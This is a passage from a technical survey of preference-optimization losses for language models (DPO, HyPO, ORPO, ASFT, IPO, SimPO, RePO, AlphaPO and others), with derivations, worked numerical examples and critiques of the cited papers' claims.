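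Yuan and colleagues propose using the reference only on some pairs. They call a pair pessimistic if the reference model gives the loser a higher summed log-probability than the winner, so that $g<0$. On such a pair, DPO's weight shrinks as soon as the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still gives the loser the higher log-probability. They call this premature satisfaction.

Their example has $\beta=1$, a reference gap of −3 and a policy gap of −1. DPO's argument is $-1-(-3)=2$, and the weight is 0.119. The policy still makes the loser $e$ times as probable as the winner, but the pair has lost most of its influence. Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces a negative reference gap with zero:

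$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta-\max\{0,g\})\big).$$

In the example, the argument falls to −1 and the weight rises to 0.731. The loss equals the DPO loss on pairs with $g\ge0$ and CPO's preference term on pessimistic pairs, where $g<0$.

Whether DPO's gradient shrinks too early depends on what the policy should achieve. A sigmoid argument of 2 corresponds to an 88% preference for the winner. If 88% of annotators do prefer it, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective has exactly this gap of −1, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward, and DPO training should stop there. HyPO's correction makes sense if the winner should be more probable than the loser regardless of the reference model.

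With summed log-probabilities, that goal also reintroduces a dependence on length. In the running example, HyPO ignores the reference gap of −105, so its weight is CPO's 0.9997 instead of DPO's 0.076. If the lengths are swapped, so that the winner has 100 tokens and the loser 200, and all the per-token averages stay the same, the reference gap becomes +120. HyPO then coincides with DPO, and both give a weight of 0.12. HyPO's weight is therefore about eight times as large when the winner is the longer response, although the policy's preference per token is the same.

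Yuan and colleagues measured summed log-probability gaps on UltraFeedback under three versions of Llama 3 8B. Stronger models were pessimistic less often, but even a model already trained with SimPO was pessimistic on about 45% of pairs. They take this as a limit on how much a better reference can help DPO. But SimPO trains average log-probabilities, so a model can rank a pair correctly by SimPO's measure and still have a negative summed gap because the winner is longer.

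The cleanest test of the clipping itself compares DPO and HyPO with the same starting model, reference and hyperparameters. The share of evaluation pairs with a positive summed policy gap was 55.9% after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2, HyPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO's. (The two identical percentages are a coincidence.)

The main results come from a stronger recipe, which also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and requires the policy gap to exceed the clipped reference gap by 10. Yuan and colleagues report that this recipe improves on DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms. In their ablation on two Llama 3 models, DPO scored 32.1, clipping alone 36.8 and the full recipe 41.0, averaged over raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Clipping alone therefore gave about half of the full recipe's gain over DPO and scored about the same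 as SimPO, which averaged 36.5 on the same models.

The length effect may be present in one setting, Mistral 7B Instruct. There, HyPO's full recipe had a raw win rate of 47.9% but a length-controlled rate of only 38.9%, compared with 40.0% and 38.4% for SimPO. In the other three settings, HyPO's length-controlled rate exceeded its raw rate, so longer answers cannot explain its results in general.

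Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels pose a risk for HyPO. If a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other response, DPO reduces the pair's weight once the policy has moved a little, whereas HyPO keeps training the policy towards the wrong response. Clipping also has the same calibration problem as a constant margin. When a pair appears with both labels, clipping removes the reference gap in one direction and keeps it in the other, so the two outcome probabilities sum to less than one.

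### When DPO and RLHF agree

Yang and colleagues draw a more far-reaching conclusion from pessimistic pairs. Let $\Delta r^*$ be the true reward of the winner minus that of the loser. The closed form of the RLHF optimum gives it a policy gap of

$$\Delta^*=g+\frac{\Delta r^*}{\beta}.$$

Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $\Delta^*>0$ for every pair in the data, meaning that the RLHF optimum makes each winner more probable than its loser. They argue that the two methods optimise different objectives when a sufficiently negative reference gap violates this condition.

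The theorem seems to conflict with DPO's derivation, which never uses the sign of $\Delta^*$. Yang and colleagues agree in their appendix that the substitution behind DPO works for either sign. To argue for the condition, they take a pair that violates it, shift the RLHF optimum slightly towards the winner and show that the DPO loss falls, so the RLHF optimum does not minimise that loss.

This step counts the pair with only one label. The loss on a single label falls whenever the policy gap grows, so the same argument would also rule out equivalence for pairs that satisfy the condition. The other half of the proof, which establishes equivalence when the condition holds, relies on labels in Bradley–Terry proportions. With such labels the reverse label also occurs, with probability $\sigma(-\Delta r^*)$, and the expected DPO loss on the pair is

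$$-\sigma(\Delta r^*)\log\sigma(z)-\sigma(-\Delta r^*)\log\sigma(-z),\qquad z=\beta(\Delta-g).$$

Its minimum is at $z=\Delta r^*$, or $\Delta=g+\Delta r^*/\beta$, which is the RLHF optimum whether or not it is positive.

With $\beta=0.1$, 75% agreement and a reference gap of −20, the true reward difference is 1.10, so the RLHF optimum has a gap of $-20+11=-9$ and violates the condition. DPO's loss on labels split 75 to 25 also has its minimum at −9. If every copy of the pair has the same label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit, as it would with a reference gap of +20. Whether DPO agrees with RLHF therefore depends on the distribution of the labels and the assumptions of the original derivation, not on the sign of $\Delta^*$.

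Yang and colleagues are right that neither method guarantees a winner more probable than its loser, and that DPO's gradient can become very weak before the policy makes the winner more probable. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference gap of −46.69, one standard deviation below zero in their data, DPO's gradient weight falls to 0.009 by the time the policy gap reaches zero.

They estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. The average of $\Delta r^*/\beta$ is only 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02, or a preference of 50.5% under the Bradley–Terry model. Because this correction is so small, the 45.5% is close to the share of pairs with a negative reference gap. If annotators agreed 75% of the time, the correction would be 11 instead of 0.20, and the share of violations would be about 37%, assuming roughly normal reference gaps.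 That is still a large share, but differences in length contribute to it.

Their remedy is Constrained Preference Optimization (unrelated to Xu and colleagues' CPO), which adds a reward for positive policy gaps to the RLHF objective. The result is DPO with an extra margin of

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This formula is unusable with the probabilities of whole responses. In the running example, the reference model gives the winner a probability of $e^{-220}$, so the paper's setting of $\gamma=0.25$ would make the margin about $10^{95}$. The setting makes sense only on a different scale, such as each response's average probability per token, which would give a margin of 1.54.

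On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6% and SimPO scored 30.0%, with overlapping 90% confidence intervals. The differences were much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model. They fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used it as both the starting point and the reference for training on the remaining pairs. DPO reached length-controlled win rates between 15% and 17%, and their method reached between 24% and 28%. An extra positive margin thus seems most useful when the reference model is poor.

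Yang and colleagues also derive a version with a hard constraint, under which the policy gap on every pair must be at least some threshold $c$. The total margin in this loss, before multiplication by $\beta$, is the left-hand side of

$$g+\frac1\tau\log\!\big(1+e^{\tau(c-g)}\big)=\frac1\tau\log\!\big(e^{\tau g}+e^{\tau c}\big)=c+\frac1\tau\log\!\big(1+e^{\tau(g-c)}\big),$$

where $\tau$ controls how smooth the function is. The right-hand side is the margin in a smoothed version of HyPO that Yuan and colleagues give, so the two papers arrive at the same loss from different starting points. As $\tau$ grows, the margin approaches $\max\{g,c\}$, which is HyPO's clipped gap when $c=0$.

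Yang and colleagues report no experiments with the hard-constraint loss, but they did test DPO with a reference gap clipped at zero. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this version had a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, ten points below their own method. They did not include ordinary DPO in that comparison, so we can't tell whether clipping helped or hurt.

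## Odds ratios and added supervised terms

Unlike SimPO, ORPO has no target margin, uses a log-odds score, and adds a supervised term for the winner. When the two responses have similar probabilities per token, switching to log-odds does little more than change $\beta$. The supervised term has a much larger effect on the gradient.

### The log-odds score

The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3. Hong and colleagues apply this to $p(y)$, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the winner and the loser, the loss on one pair is

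$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

In the running example, the average log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.2 give $p_w=0.368$ and $p_l=0.301$. The odds are 0.582 and 0.431, and the log of their ratio is the score difference of 0.300 mentioned earlier. The preference term, before multiplication by $\lambda$, is therefore $-\log\sigma(0.300)=0.554$.

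Hong and colleagues interpret odds of $k$ as meaning that the model is $k$ times more likely to generate the response than not to. That would be true if $p(y)$ were the probability of the whole response, but it is averaged over tokens. The winner's actual probability is $e^{-200}$, while its odds of 0.582 describe a typical token. Without the averaging, using odds instead of probabilities would make almost no difference. $1-p$ would equal 1 to more than 80 decimal places, so the log-odds would effectively equal the log-probability, and the preference term would be CPO's with $\beta=1$.

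Hong and colleagues use odds because, they argue, a ratio of probabilities suppresses the loser too strongly when preference training and SFT happen together. Suppose the winner's average log-probability stays at −1.0 and the argument of the logistic function has to reach 2. The loser's average log-probability must then fall to −3.0 with a probability ratio and $\beta=1$, but only to −2.6 with an odds ratio. When Hong and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback with each ratio, the losers' log-probabilities soon fell below −4 with the probability ratio, but with the odds ratio they fell that far only after the model had overfitted. But the choice of $\beta$ can matter far more than the choice of ratio. At $\beta=0.2$, one of the values in their analysis, the probability ratio would require the loser to fall to −11.

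### When ORPO approaches SimPO

Since $\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log p-\log(1-p)$, the log-odds gap splits into two parts:

$$\big(\log p_w-\log p_l\big)+\log\frac{1-p_l}{1-p_w}.$$

The bracket on the left is SimPO's score difference with $\beta=1$, and the other part vanishes as both probabilities approach zero. In that limit, ORPO's preference term becomes SimPO's loss with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$. If the averages in the example were −4.0 and −4.2, the log-odds gap would be 0.203 and SimPO's score difference would be 0.200.

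Per-token probabilities are usually much larger than the typical 1.8% implied by an average log-probability of −4, because a language model can predict most tokens of a fluent response fairly well from the ones before. At the example's averages, the extra part is 0.100, a third of the whole gap. It always has the same sign as the log-probability gap, so switching to odds enlarges the difference.

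The enlargement comes from the factor $1/(1-p)$, by which log-odds multiply each response's gradient. It is about 1 when $p$ is near zero, 1.58 for the winner in the example and 10 at $p=0.9$. The more probable response gets the larger push, so the factor favours the winner once the policy ranks the pair correctly. Hong and colleagues write the opposite, that the factor amplifies the gradient when the probability is low.

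### A bound in terms of average log-probabilities

Zhao and colleagues relate the two losses without assuming small probabilities. Let $u=\log p$ be a response's average log-probability and $\varphi(u)=u-\log(1-e^u)$ its log-odds. The slope is $\varphi'(u)=1/(1-e^u)$, which increases with $u$, so $\varphi$ is convex and lies on or above each of its tangents. Taking the tangent at the loser gives

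$$\varphi(u_w)-\varphi(u_l)\;\ge\;\frac{u_w-u_l}{1-p_l}.$$

The logistic loss decreases as its argument grows. Replacing the log-odds gap with the right-hand side therefore gives an upper bound on ORPO's preference term:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\varphi(u_w)-\varphi(u_l)\big)\;\le\;-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_w-u_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

For the running example, the argument of the bound is $0.2/0.699=0.286$ and its value is 0.560, compared with 0.554 for the loss itself.

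The bound holds even without Zhao and colleagues' assumption that the winner has the higher average log-probability, because a convex function lies above its tangent on both sides of the point where they touch. If the two responses swapped averages, the log-odds gap would be −0.300 and the bound's argument would be $-0.2/0.632=-0.316$, which is still smaller.

The tangent at the winner gives the opposite inequality, with $1-p_w$ in the denominator. In the example, the log-odds gap therefore lies between 0.286 and 0.316. In general, the gap equals $(u_w-u_l)/(1-\tilde p)$ for some $\tilde p$ between $p_l$ and $p_w$, so ORPO's preference term has the same value as SimPO's loss with $\gamma=0$ and a $\beta$ specific to the pair. In the example, this $\beta$ is 1.50, which is below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO.

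Zhao and colleagues call their bound sharp because its error shrinks with the square of the gap, and conclude that minimising ORPO's loss amounts to length-normalised DPO without a reference model, with $\beta=1/(1-p_l)$. This is approximately true when the gap is small, but training is meant to widen it. For average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2.5, the preference term is 0.056 and the bound is 0.107, nearly twice as large.

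Minimising an upper bound can also lead to a different solution from minimising the loss itself. Suppose training makes every token of the winner almost certain and leaves the loser's average log-probability at −1.2. ORPO's preference term then approaches zero, so the pair can barely reduce it further. The bound falls only to 0.165, because its argument cannot exceed $1.2/0.699=1.72$ until the loser becomes less probable. The gradients also differ from the start. In the example, a small rise in $u_w$ increases ORPO's argument by 1.58 times that rise and the bound's argument by 1.43 times.

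### ASFT and the likelihood inside the preference term

A closely related loss treats the two responses separately. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, short for Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning, apply the logistic function to each response's log-odds instead of to their difference. Because $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability, their alignment term simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\varphi(u_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\varphi(u_l)\big)=-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l).$$

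This is the standard loss for a binary classifier that should label the winner 1 and the loser 0. It does not fit the shared form $f(s_w-s_l-m)$, because raising both scores equally changes the loss. The full ASFT loss adds $-\log p_w$ again and multiplies the alignment term by a coefficient, written $\lambda$ as for ORPO.

Wang and colleagues write these formulas with the probability of the whole response. If the formulas were applied as written, $1-p_l$ would be practically 1 and the loss would reduce to supervised fine-tuning on the winners. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists ASFT among the losses that normalise by length, which makes $p_l$ large enough for the loser's term to affect the loss.

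They also prove an identity between ASFT and ORPO, which has a short derivation. Let $A=p_w(1-p_l)$ and $B=p_l(1-p_w)$. ORPO's log-odds gap is $\log(A/B)$, and $\sigma(\log(A/B))=A/(A+B)$, so

$$\underbrace{-\log\frac{A}{A+B}}_{\text{ORPO preference term}}=\underbrace{-\log A}_{\text{ASFT alignment term}}+\;\log(A+B).$$

In Richardson and colleagues' logical reading, $A$ is the weight of "only the winner is valid" and $B$ is the weight of "only the loser is valid". ASFT's alignment term favours a large $A$, while ORPO's odds-ratio term only favours an $A$ that is large relative to $B$. For the running example, $A=0.257$ and $B=0.190$. ASFT's alignment term is $1.000+0.358=1.358$ and $\log(A+B)$ is −0.804. Their sum is ORPO's odds-ratio term, 0.554.

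$A+B$ is the probability that exactly one of two independent events happens, so it never exceeds 1. ASFT's term is therefore always at least as large as ORPO's, and adding the same supervised term to both preserves the order. Gorbatovski and colleagues derive the inequality under the condition $p_w+p_l\le1$, but it also holds when that condition fails. This is useful because geometric means of token probabilities can violate the condition. For example, if two responses both have an average token log-probability of −0.5, each has $p\approx0.607$, and the sum is about 1.21.

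Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that minimising ASFT "automatically minimizes" ORPO. This follows from the inequality only at the extreme where both losses reach zero. If training raised the averages in the example to −0.7 for the winner and −0.8 for the loser, ASFT's alignment term would fall from 1.358 to 1.297 while ORPO's preference term rose from 0.554 to 0.603. Supervised fine-tuning often raises the probabilities of both responses, as Hong and colleagues' experiment with the 350-million-parameter model showed.

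The identity also shows that ORPO's preference term contains $-\log p_w$, the supervised loss on the winner. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore suggest that an explicit supervised term may be redundant, and test the idea by moving supervised training into a separate stage. The argument is straightforward for ASFT, because its full loss is $-(1+\lambda)\log p_w-\lambda\log(1-p_l)$. In ORPO, however, $\log(A+B)$ cancels part of the likelihood term. SimPO with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$ has the same kind of decomposition, since its loss equals $-\log p_w+\log(p_w+p_l)$, but it is not usually described as including supervised fine-tuning.

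### What a supervised term adds to the gradient

The table gives the factor by which each loss pushes each of the two average log-probabilities. A positive factor means an upward push. The left pair of columns uses the running example. In the right pair, the loser has fallen to −3.0 and the winner is still at −1.0.

| Loss | Winner | Loser | Winner, after loser falls | Loser, after loser falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
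| Supervised term alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SimPO, $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0$ | 0.450 | −0.450 | 0.119 | −0.119 |
| ORPO preference term | 0.673 | −0.609 | 0.131 | −0.087 |
| ASFT alignment term | 1 | −0.431 | 1 | −0.052 |
| Full ORPO, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.067 | −0.061 | 1.013 | −0.009 |
| Full ASFT, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.100 | −0.043 | 1.100 | −0.005 |

The factor with which ORPO's preference term pushes up the winner falls from 0.673 to 0.131 once the loser has become less probable, even though the winner is no more probable than before. This may be acceptable for a model that has been through SFT. But a pretrained model still has to learn to answer questions in the desired format and style, and the preference term does little to train this once the winner leads by enough. ORPO's explicit supervised term keeps a factor of 1 on the winner however large the lead is. ASFT's alignment term already does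 this, so adding an explicit supervised term only increases the factor.

ORPO's supervised term, like CPO's, penalises a fall in the winner's probability. If the winner's average log-probability per token fell to −2.0 and the loser's to −4.0, ORPO's preference term would improve from 0.554 to 0.113, but the full loss with $\lambda=0.1$ would rise from 1.055 to 2.011. Because CPO's supervised term sums over tokens, its gradient with respect to the winner's log-probability is at least ten times that of the preference term when $\beta=0.1$.

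Even so, the winner can lose probability during training. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two average log-probabilities, and $a$ and $b$ the sizes of the pushes in the table. A small gradient step on this pair changes the winner's average in proportion to

$$a\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2-b\,g_w\cdot g_l.$$

Responses to the same prompt often share words and style, so their gradients can overlap, and lowering the loser's probability can also lower the winner's. The winner's probability falls only when the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $(a/b)\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. In the running example, $a/b$ is 1.1 for ORPO's preference term alone, 2.7 for the full loss with $\lambda=1$, and 17.5 with $\lambda=0.1$.

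Hong and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback follow this order. With $\lambda=0.1$, the winners' log-probabilities rose and the losers' did not fall. With $\lambda=0.5$, the winners' rose and the losers' fell, and with $\lambda=1$, both fell. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 multi-turn questions, the model trained with $\lambda=1$ did worse than the one trained with $\lambda=0.1$ on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on the humanities and role-play. The coefficient alone does not determine the outcome, since in the 350-million-parameter model, also trained with $\lambda=1$, the winners' log-probabilities stayed level with those from supervised training.

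At $\lambda=0.1$, the table's factors for full ORPO and full ASFT are almost the same, and both are close to plain supervised training. This makes one of Wang and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback with a coefficient of 0.1 for ASFT, the value they also describe as typical for ORPO. ASFT scored 32.5% on Arena-Hard, DPO 31.8% and ORPO 28.4%. Their table gives no confidence intervals. The model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison does not test single-stage training.

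Hong and colleagues did start from pretrained models, and ORPO did better against DPO as the models grew. On HH-RLHF, a reward model scored ORPO's responses higher than DPO's in 41.7% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. But the DPO models had only one epoch of SFT on the winners before preference training, whereas ORPO ran for up to ten epochs with a supervised term in every step. Some of ORPO's advantage at the largest size could come from this additional supervised training rather than from the odds ratio.

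## Logistic, squared and hinge losses, and their limits

Most of the losses discussed so far use the logistic link and differ in their scores, margins or added terms. Tang and colleagues instead keep DPO's score and vary the link. They treat each preference pair as a classification problem, in which the policy predicts which of two responses people prefer. Classifiers normally minimise a smoother substitute for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, because the 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere and so gives no gradient. Each substitute $f$ gives a preference loss when applied to DPO's argument $z=\beta(\Delta-g)$, where $\Delta$ is the summed policy gap and $g$ the summed reference gap, as before.

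| Link | $f(z)$ | Pair weight $-f'(z)$ | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | $\sigma(-z)$ | DPO |
| Squared | $(z-1)^2$ | $2(1-z)$ | IPO |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-z)$ | 1 if $z<1$, otherwise 0 | SLiC |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | $e^{-z}$ | new |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0,1-z)^2$ | $2\max(0,1-z)$ | new |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | $2\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)^2$ | new |

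This is Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO). It requires $f'(0)<0$ so that, when a pair has no gap, training creates one in favour of the preferred response. In the table, IPO's target is 1, twice the value in the first section. The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues list it as convex. It decreases in $z$ but levels off at 1 for very negative $z$, which a convex function cannot do. Because the loss is nearly flat there, badly misranked pairs get almost no weight, which is useful if their labels are wrong.

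The SLiC loss in this table differs from the original. *3D-Properties* (2024) gives the original loss as $\max(0,\delta-\Delta)-\eta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, which has no reference model and includes a supervised term. The original is therefore CPO with a hinge link and margin $\delta$. Tang and colleagues leave out the supervised term and add a reference model. Their hinge loss equals the original hinge term, up to a factor of $\beta$, if the reference model gives both responses the same probability and $\delta=1/\beta$.

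### What each link fits

Tang and colleagues prove that minimising any of these losses gives the RLHF optimum for the reward function that minimises the corresponding reward-model loss. But that reward function depends on which loss is used. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer response A to B and the labels in the data match that proportion, the expected loss is $p\,f(z)+(1-p)f(-z)$. Its minimum is at $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the logistic loss and $z=2p-1$ for the squared loss.

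| Annotators who prefer A | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

DPO and IPO both fit the strength of the preference, though IPO does so on a bounded scale, while the hinge link fits only the preference's direction. When each pair has a single label, the last row applies, and only the logistic link has no finite target. In a small decision problem, Tang and colleagues found that the hinge, squared and truncated squared links kept the policy closer to the reference than the others. They also found that the links performed similarly on a summarisation task once $\beta$ was tuned for each.

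### The Ψ-PO framework

Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO in 2023, change a different function. Their framework, Ψ-PO, transforms preference probabilities instead of score gaps. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) writes the objective for each prompt as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

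where $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies the opposing response and $\Psi$ is a non-decreasing function on the interval from 0 to 1. The average of $\Psi$ over opponents acts as the reward for $y$, so DPO's closed form applies.

DPO corresponds to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this converts the preference probability to $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(x,y)$ minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective. IPO uses $\Psi(q)=q$, so the reward is the probability that $y$ is preferred to a random $y'$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting loss as $\big(\Delta-g-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$.

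The identity function keeps the reward between 0 and 1. With the log-odds, unanimous preferences have an infinite reward, and no value of $\tau$ makes the KL penalty strong enough to counter it. IPO's target is a finite gap, 5 nats (units of natural-log probability) above the reference gap at $\tau=0.1$. This target limits only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, and both could still move far from their reference values. The loser can also remain more probable than the winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that a pair with zero IPO loss is misranked whenever its reference gap is below $-1/(2\tau)$. In the running example, a reference gap of −105 gives a final policy gap of −100.

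IPO's optimum depends on which responses each response is compared with in the data. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that a response that beats every other one will get the highest probability. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B always beats C. If all three are equally common in the data, A's average win probability, counting a comparison with itself as 50%, is 0.51 and B's is 0.66, so IPO favours B over A. Chen and colleagues also prove that this reversal can't happen under any sampling distribution if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reference is uniform.

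SLiC does not fit into Ψ-PO as directly. If $\Psi$ is a step from −1 to 1 at $q=\tfrac12$, the optimum for two responses has a scaled gap of 1, as with the hinge loss. But for three equally common responses with a strict, unanimous ranking, the step function gives gaps of 2/3 between neighbours, while the hinge loss requires gaps of at least 1.

### Whether reference-free losses fit

Raheja and Pochhi state that SimPO, ORPO, KTO and GRPO are also special cases of Ψ-PO. KTO learns from individual responses labelled good or bad, and GRPO is an online reinforcement-learning method. However, Raheja and Pochhi define Ψ-PO by applying a convex function to $\beta(\Delta-g)$, which is the GPO loss because the function acts on a score gap rather than a preference probability.

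CPO's preference term fits this form with a uniform reference. SimPO fits if we average token log-probabilities instead of summing them, use the token-uniform reference and put $\gamma$ into the link, giving $f(z)=-\log\sigma(z-\gamma)$, which is convex with $f'(0)<0$. ORPO does not fit even with these changes, because its log-odds gap depends on how probable the two responses are, not only on the gap between their log-probabilities. Its supervised term doesn't fit either. KTO and GRPO don't use a loss on labelled pairs.

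SimPO has a much narrower connection to Ψ-PO as Azar and colleagues defined it. If every response has $n$ tokens and $\gamma=0$, SimPO is DPO with coefficient $\beta/n$ and a uniform reference over responses of that length. With Bradley–Terry preferences, this special case is Ψ-PO with the log-odds function. When lengths vary, SimPO's optimum maximises reward and entropy per token, whereas the Ψ-PO objective includes each response's reward once.

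### RePO as a limit of SimPO

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, replace SimPO's logistic link with a hinge. Let $M$ be the policy's average log-probability gap and $\gamma'=\gamma/\beta$ the per-token target. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RePO}}=\max(0,\gamma'-M).$$

It is also SLiC's original hinge term with averages in place of sums. To obtain it from SimPO, divide the SimPO loss by $\beta$:

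$$\frac1\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=\frac1\beta\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta(\gamma'-M)}\big).$$

This is never below $\max(0,\gamma'-M)$ and exceeds it by at most $(\log 2)/\beta$, so it converges to the RePO loss as $\beta$ grows. In the running example, $M=0.2$ and $\gamma'=0.25$:

| $\beta$ | SimPO loss divided by $\beta$ | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.622 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.993 |
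| Limit (RePO) | 0.050 | 1 |

The limit requires both scaling $\gamma$ with $\beta$ and dividing by $\beta$. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.5, the per-token target shrinks to zero as $\beta$ grows. The pair in the example then counts as satisfied, and its weight falls to 0.18 at $\beta=10$ and towards zero as $\beta$ increases further. The division is needed because SimPO's gradient contains a factor of $\beta$, which would otherwise make the gradient grow without limit on every unsatisfied pair. Wu, Huang and colleagues state in their lemma that the two gradients become equal, but they leave out this factor. They argue elsewhere that it makes little difference in practice, because the Adam optimiser largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient.

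They also call the hinge the convex envelope of the 0–1 loss, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds it. This claim is true only if $M-\gamma'$ is bounded below, because the convex envelope over the whole real line is zero.

With $\gamma'$ fixed, SimPO's results on AlpacaEval 2 improved as Wu, Huang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 1 to 10, and then levelled off. RePO's win rates, 51.1% with Llama 3 8B and 66.6% with Gemma 2 9B, were close to SimPO's at large $\beta$. Their SimPO runs with $\beta=10$ used per-token targets of 0.3 and 0.4, or $\gamma=3$ and $\gamma=4$ in this report's notation, which are well above the usual range.

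RePO stops training on a pair once $M$ exceeds $\gamma'$. The share of such pairs rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400. RePO has one fewer setting than SimPO, but it is sensitive to the remaining one, $\gamma'$. As $\gamma'$ increased, win rates rose and then fell, while the average gap kept growing.

### Changing the score: AlphaPO and SimPER

Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, keep the logistic link and change the logarithm in SimPO's score. With $p$ for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, the AlphaPO score is

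$$s_\alpha(y)=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big(1-p^{-\alpha}\big).$$

For small $\alpha$, $p^{-\alpha}\approx1-\alpha\log p$, so the score tends to SimPO's $\beta\log p$ as $\alpha\to0$. Its slope with respect to $\log p$ is $\beta p^{-\alpha}$. A positive $\alpha$ therefore amplifies the gradient of the less probable response and a negative one that of the more probable response. For the running example with $\beta=1$:

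| $\alpha$ | Score gap | Slope for winner | Slope for loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.067 | 0.368 | 0.301 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 0.200 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.602 | 2.718 | 3.320 |

Gupta, Tang and colleagues report relative improvements of about 7% to 10% over SimPO on instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 15% to 50% over DPO.

At $\alpha=-1$, AlphaPO's score is $\beta(p-1)$ and the gap is $\beta(p_w-p_l)$. *SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) minimises $-p_w+p_l$, which it describes as the difference between two inverse perplexities. SimPER is therefore exactly this score with the linear link $f(z)=-z$. AlphaPO's own logistic link gives SimPER only as a limit, for small $\beta$. The gap lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, so with $\gamma=0$ and a small $\beta$ the logistic weight is close to 1/2 for every pair (between 0.475 and 0.525 at $\beta=0.1$).

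SimPER has no hyperparameters because, with a linear link, $\beta$ only rescales the loss and $\gamma$ only adds a constant, which has no gradient. The choice of $\alpha=-1$ is still built into the loss.

Xiao and colleagues favour this score because it barely pushes down a loser that is already improbable. If the loser's average log-probability falls to −3.0 while the winner's stays at −1.0, the winner's factor is 0.368 and the loser's is 0.050. SimPO pushes both averages equally hard. In training on Mistral 7B, the winners' likelihoods fell less under SimPER than under any SimPO setting tested. But the same factor weakens learning from improbable winners, so a winner at −3.0 also has a factor of only 0.050.

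### Ratio matching

The loss in Kim, Bae and colleagues' *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) changes the pair weights but not the policy that training aims for. They describe DPO as matching two ratios. In the data, the odds that annotators prefer the loser to the winner are $R_{\text{data}}=(1-p)/p$. The model's version is $R=e^{-z}$, where $z$ is DPO's argument. Their method, Bregman Preference Optimization (BPO), measures the mismatch with a strictly convex function $h$, which leads to the loss

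$$h'(R)\,R-h(R)-h'(1/R).$$

One choice of $h$ turns the BPO loss into $\log(1+R)$, which is the DPO loss. With enough model capacity, every valid $h$ gives a loss with the same optimum as DPO, so BPO is a narrower generalisation of DPO than GPO is. IPO is not a member of the BPO family, because its optimum is different and its weight can become negative.

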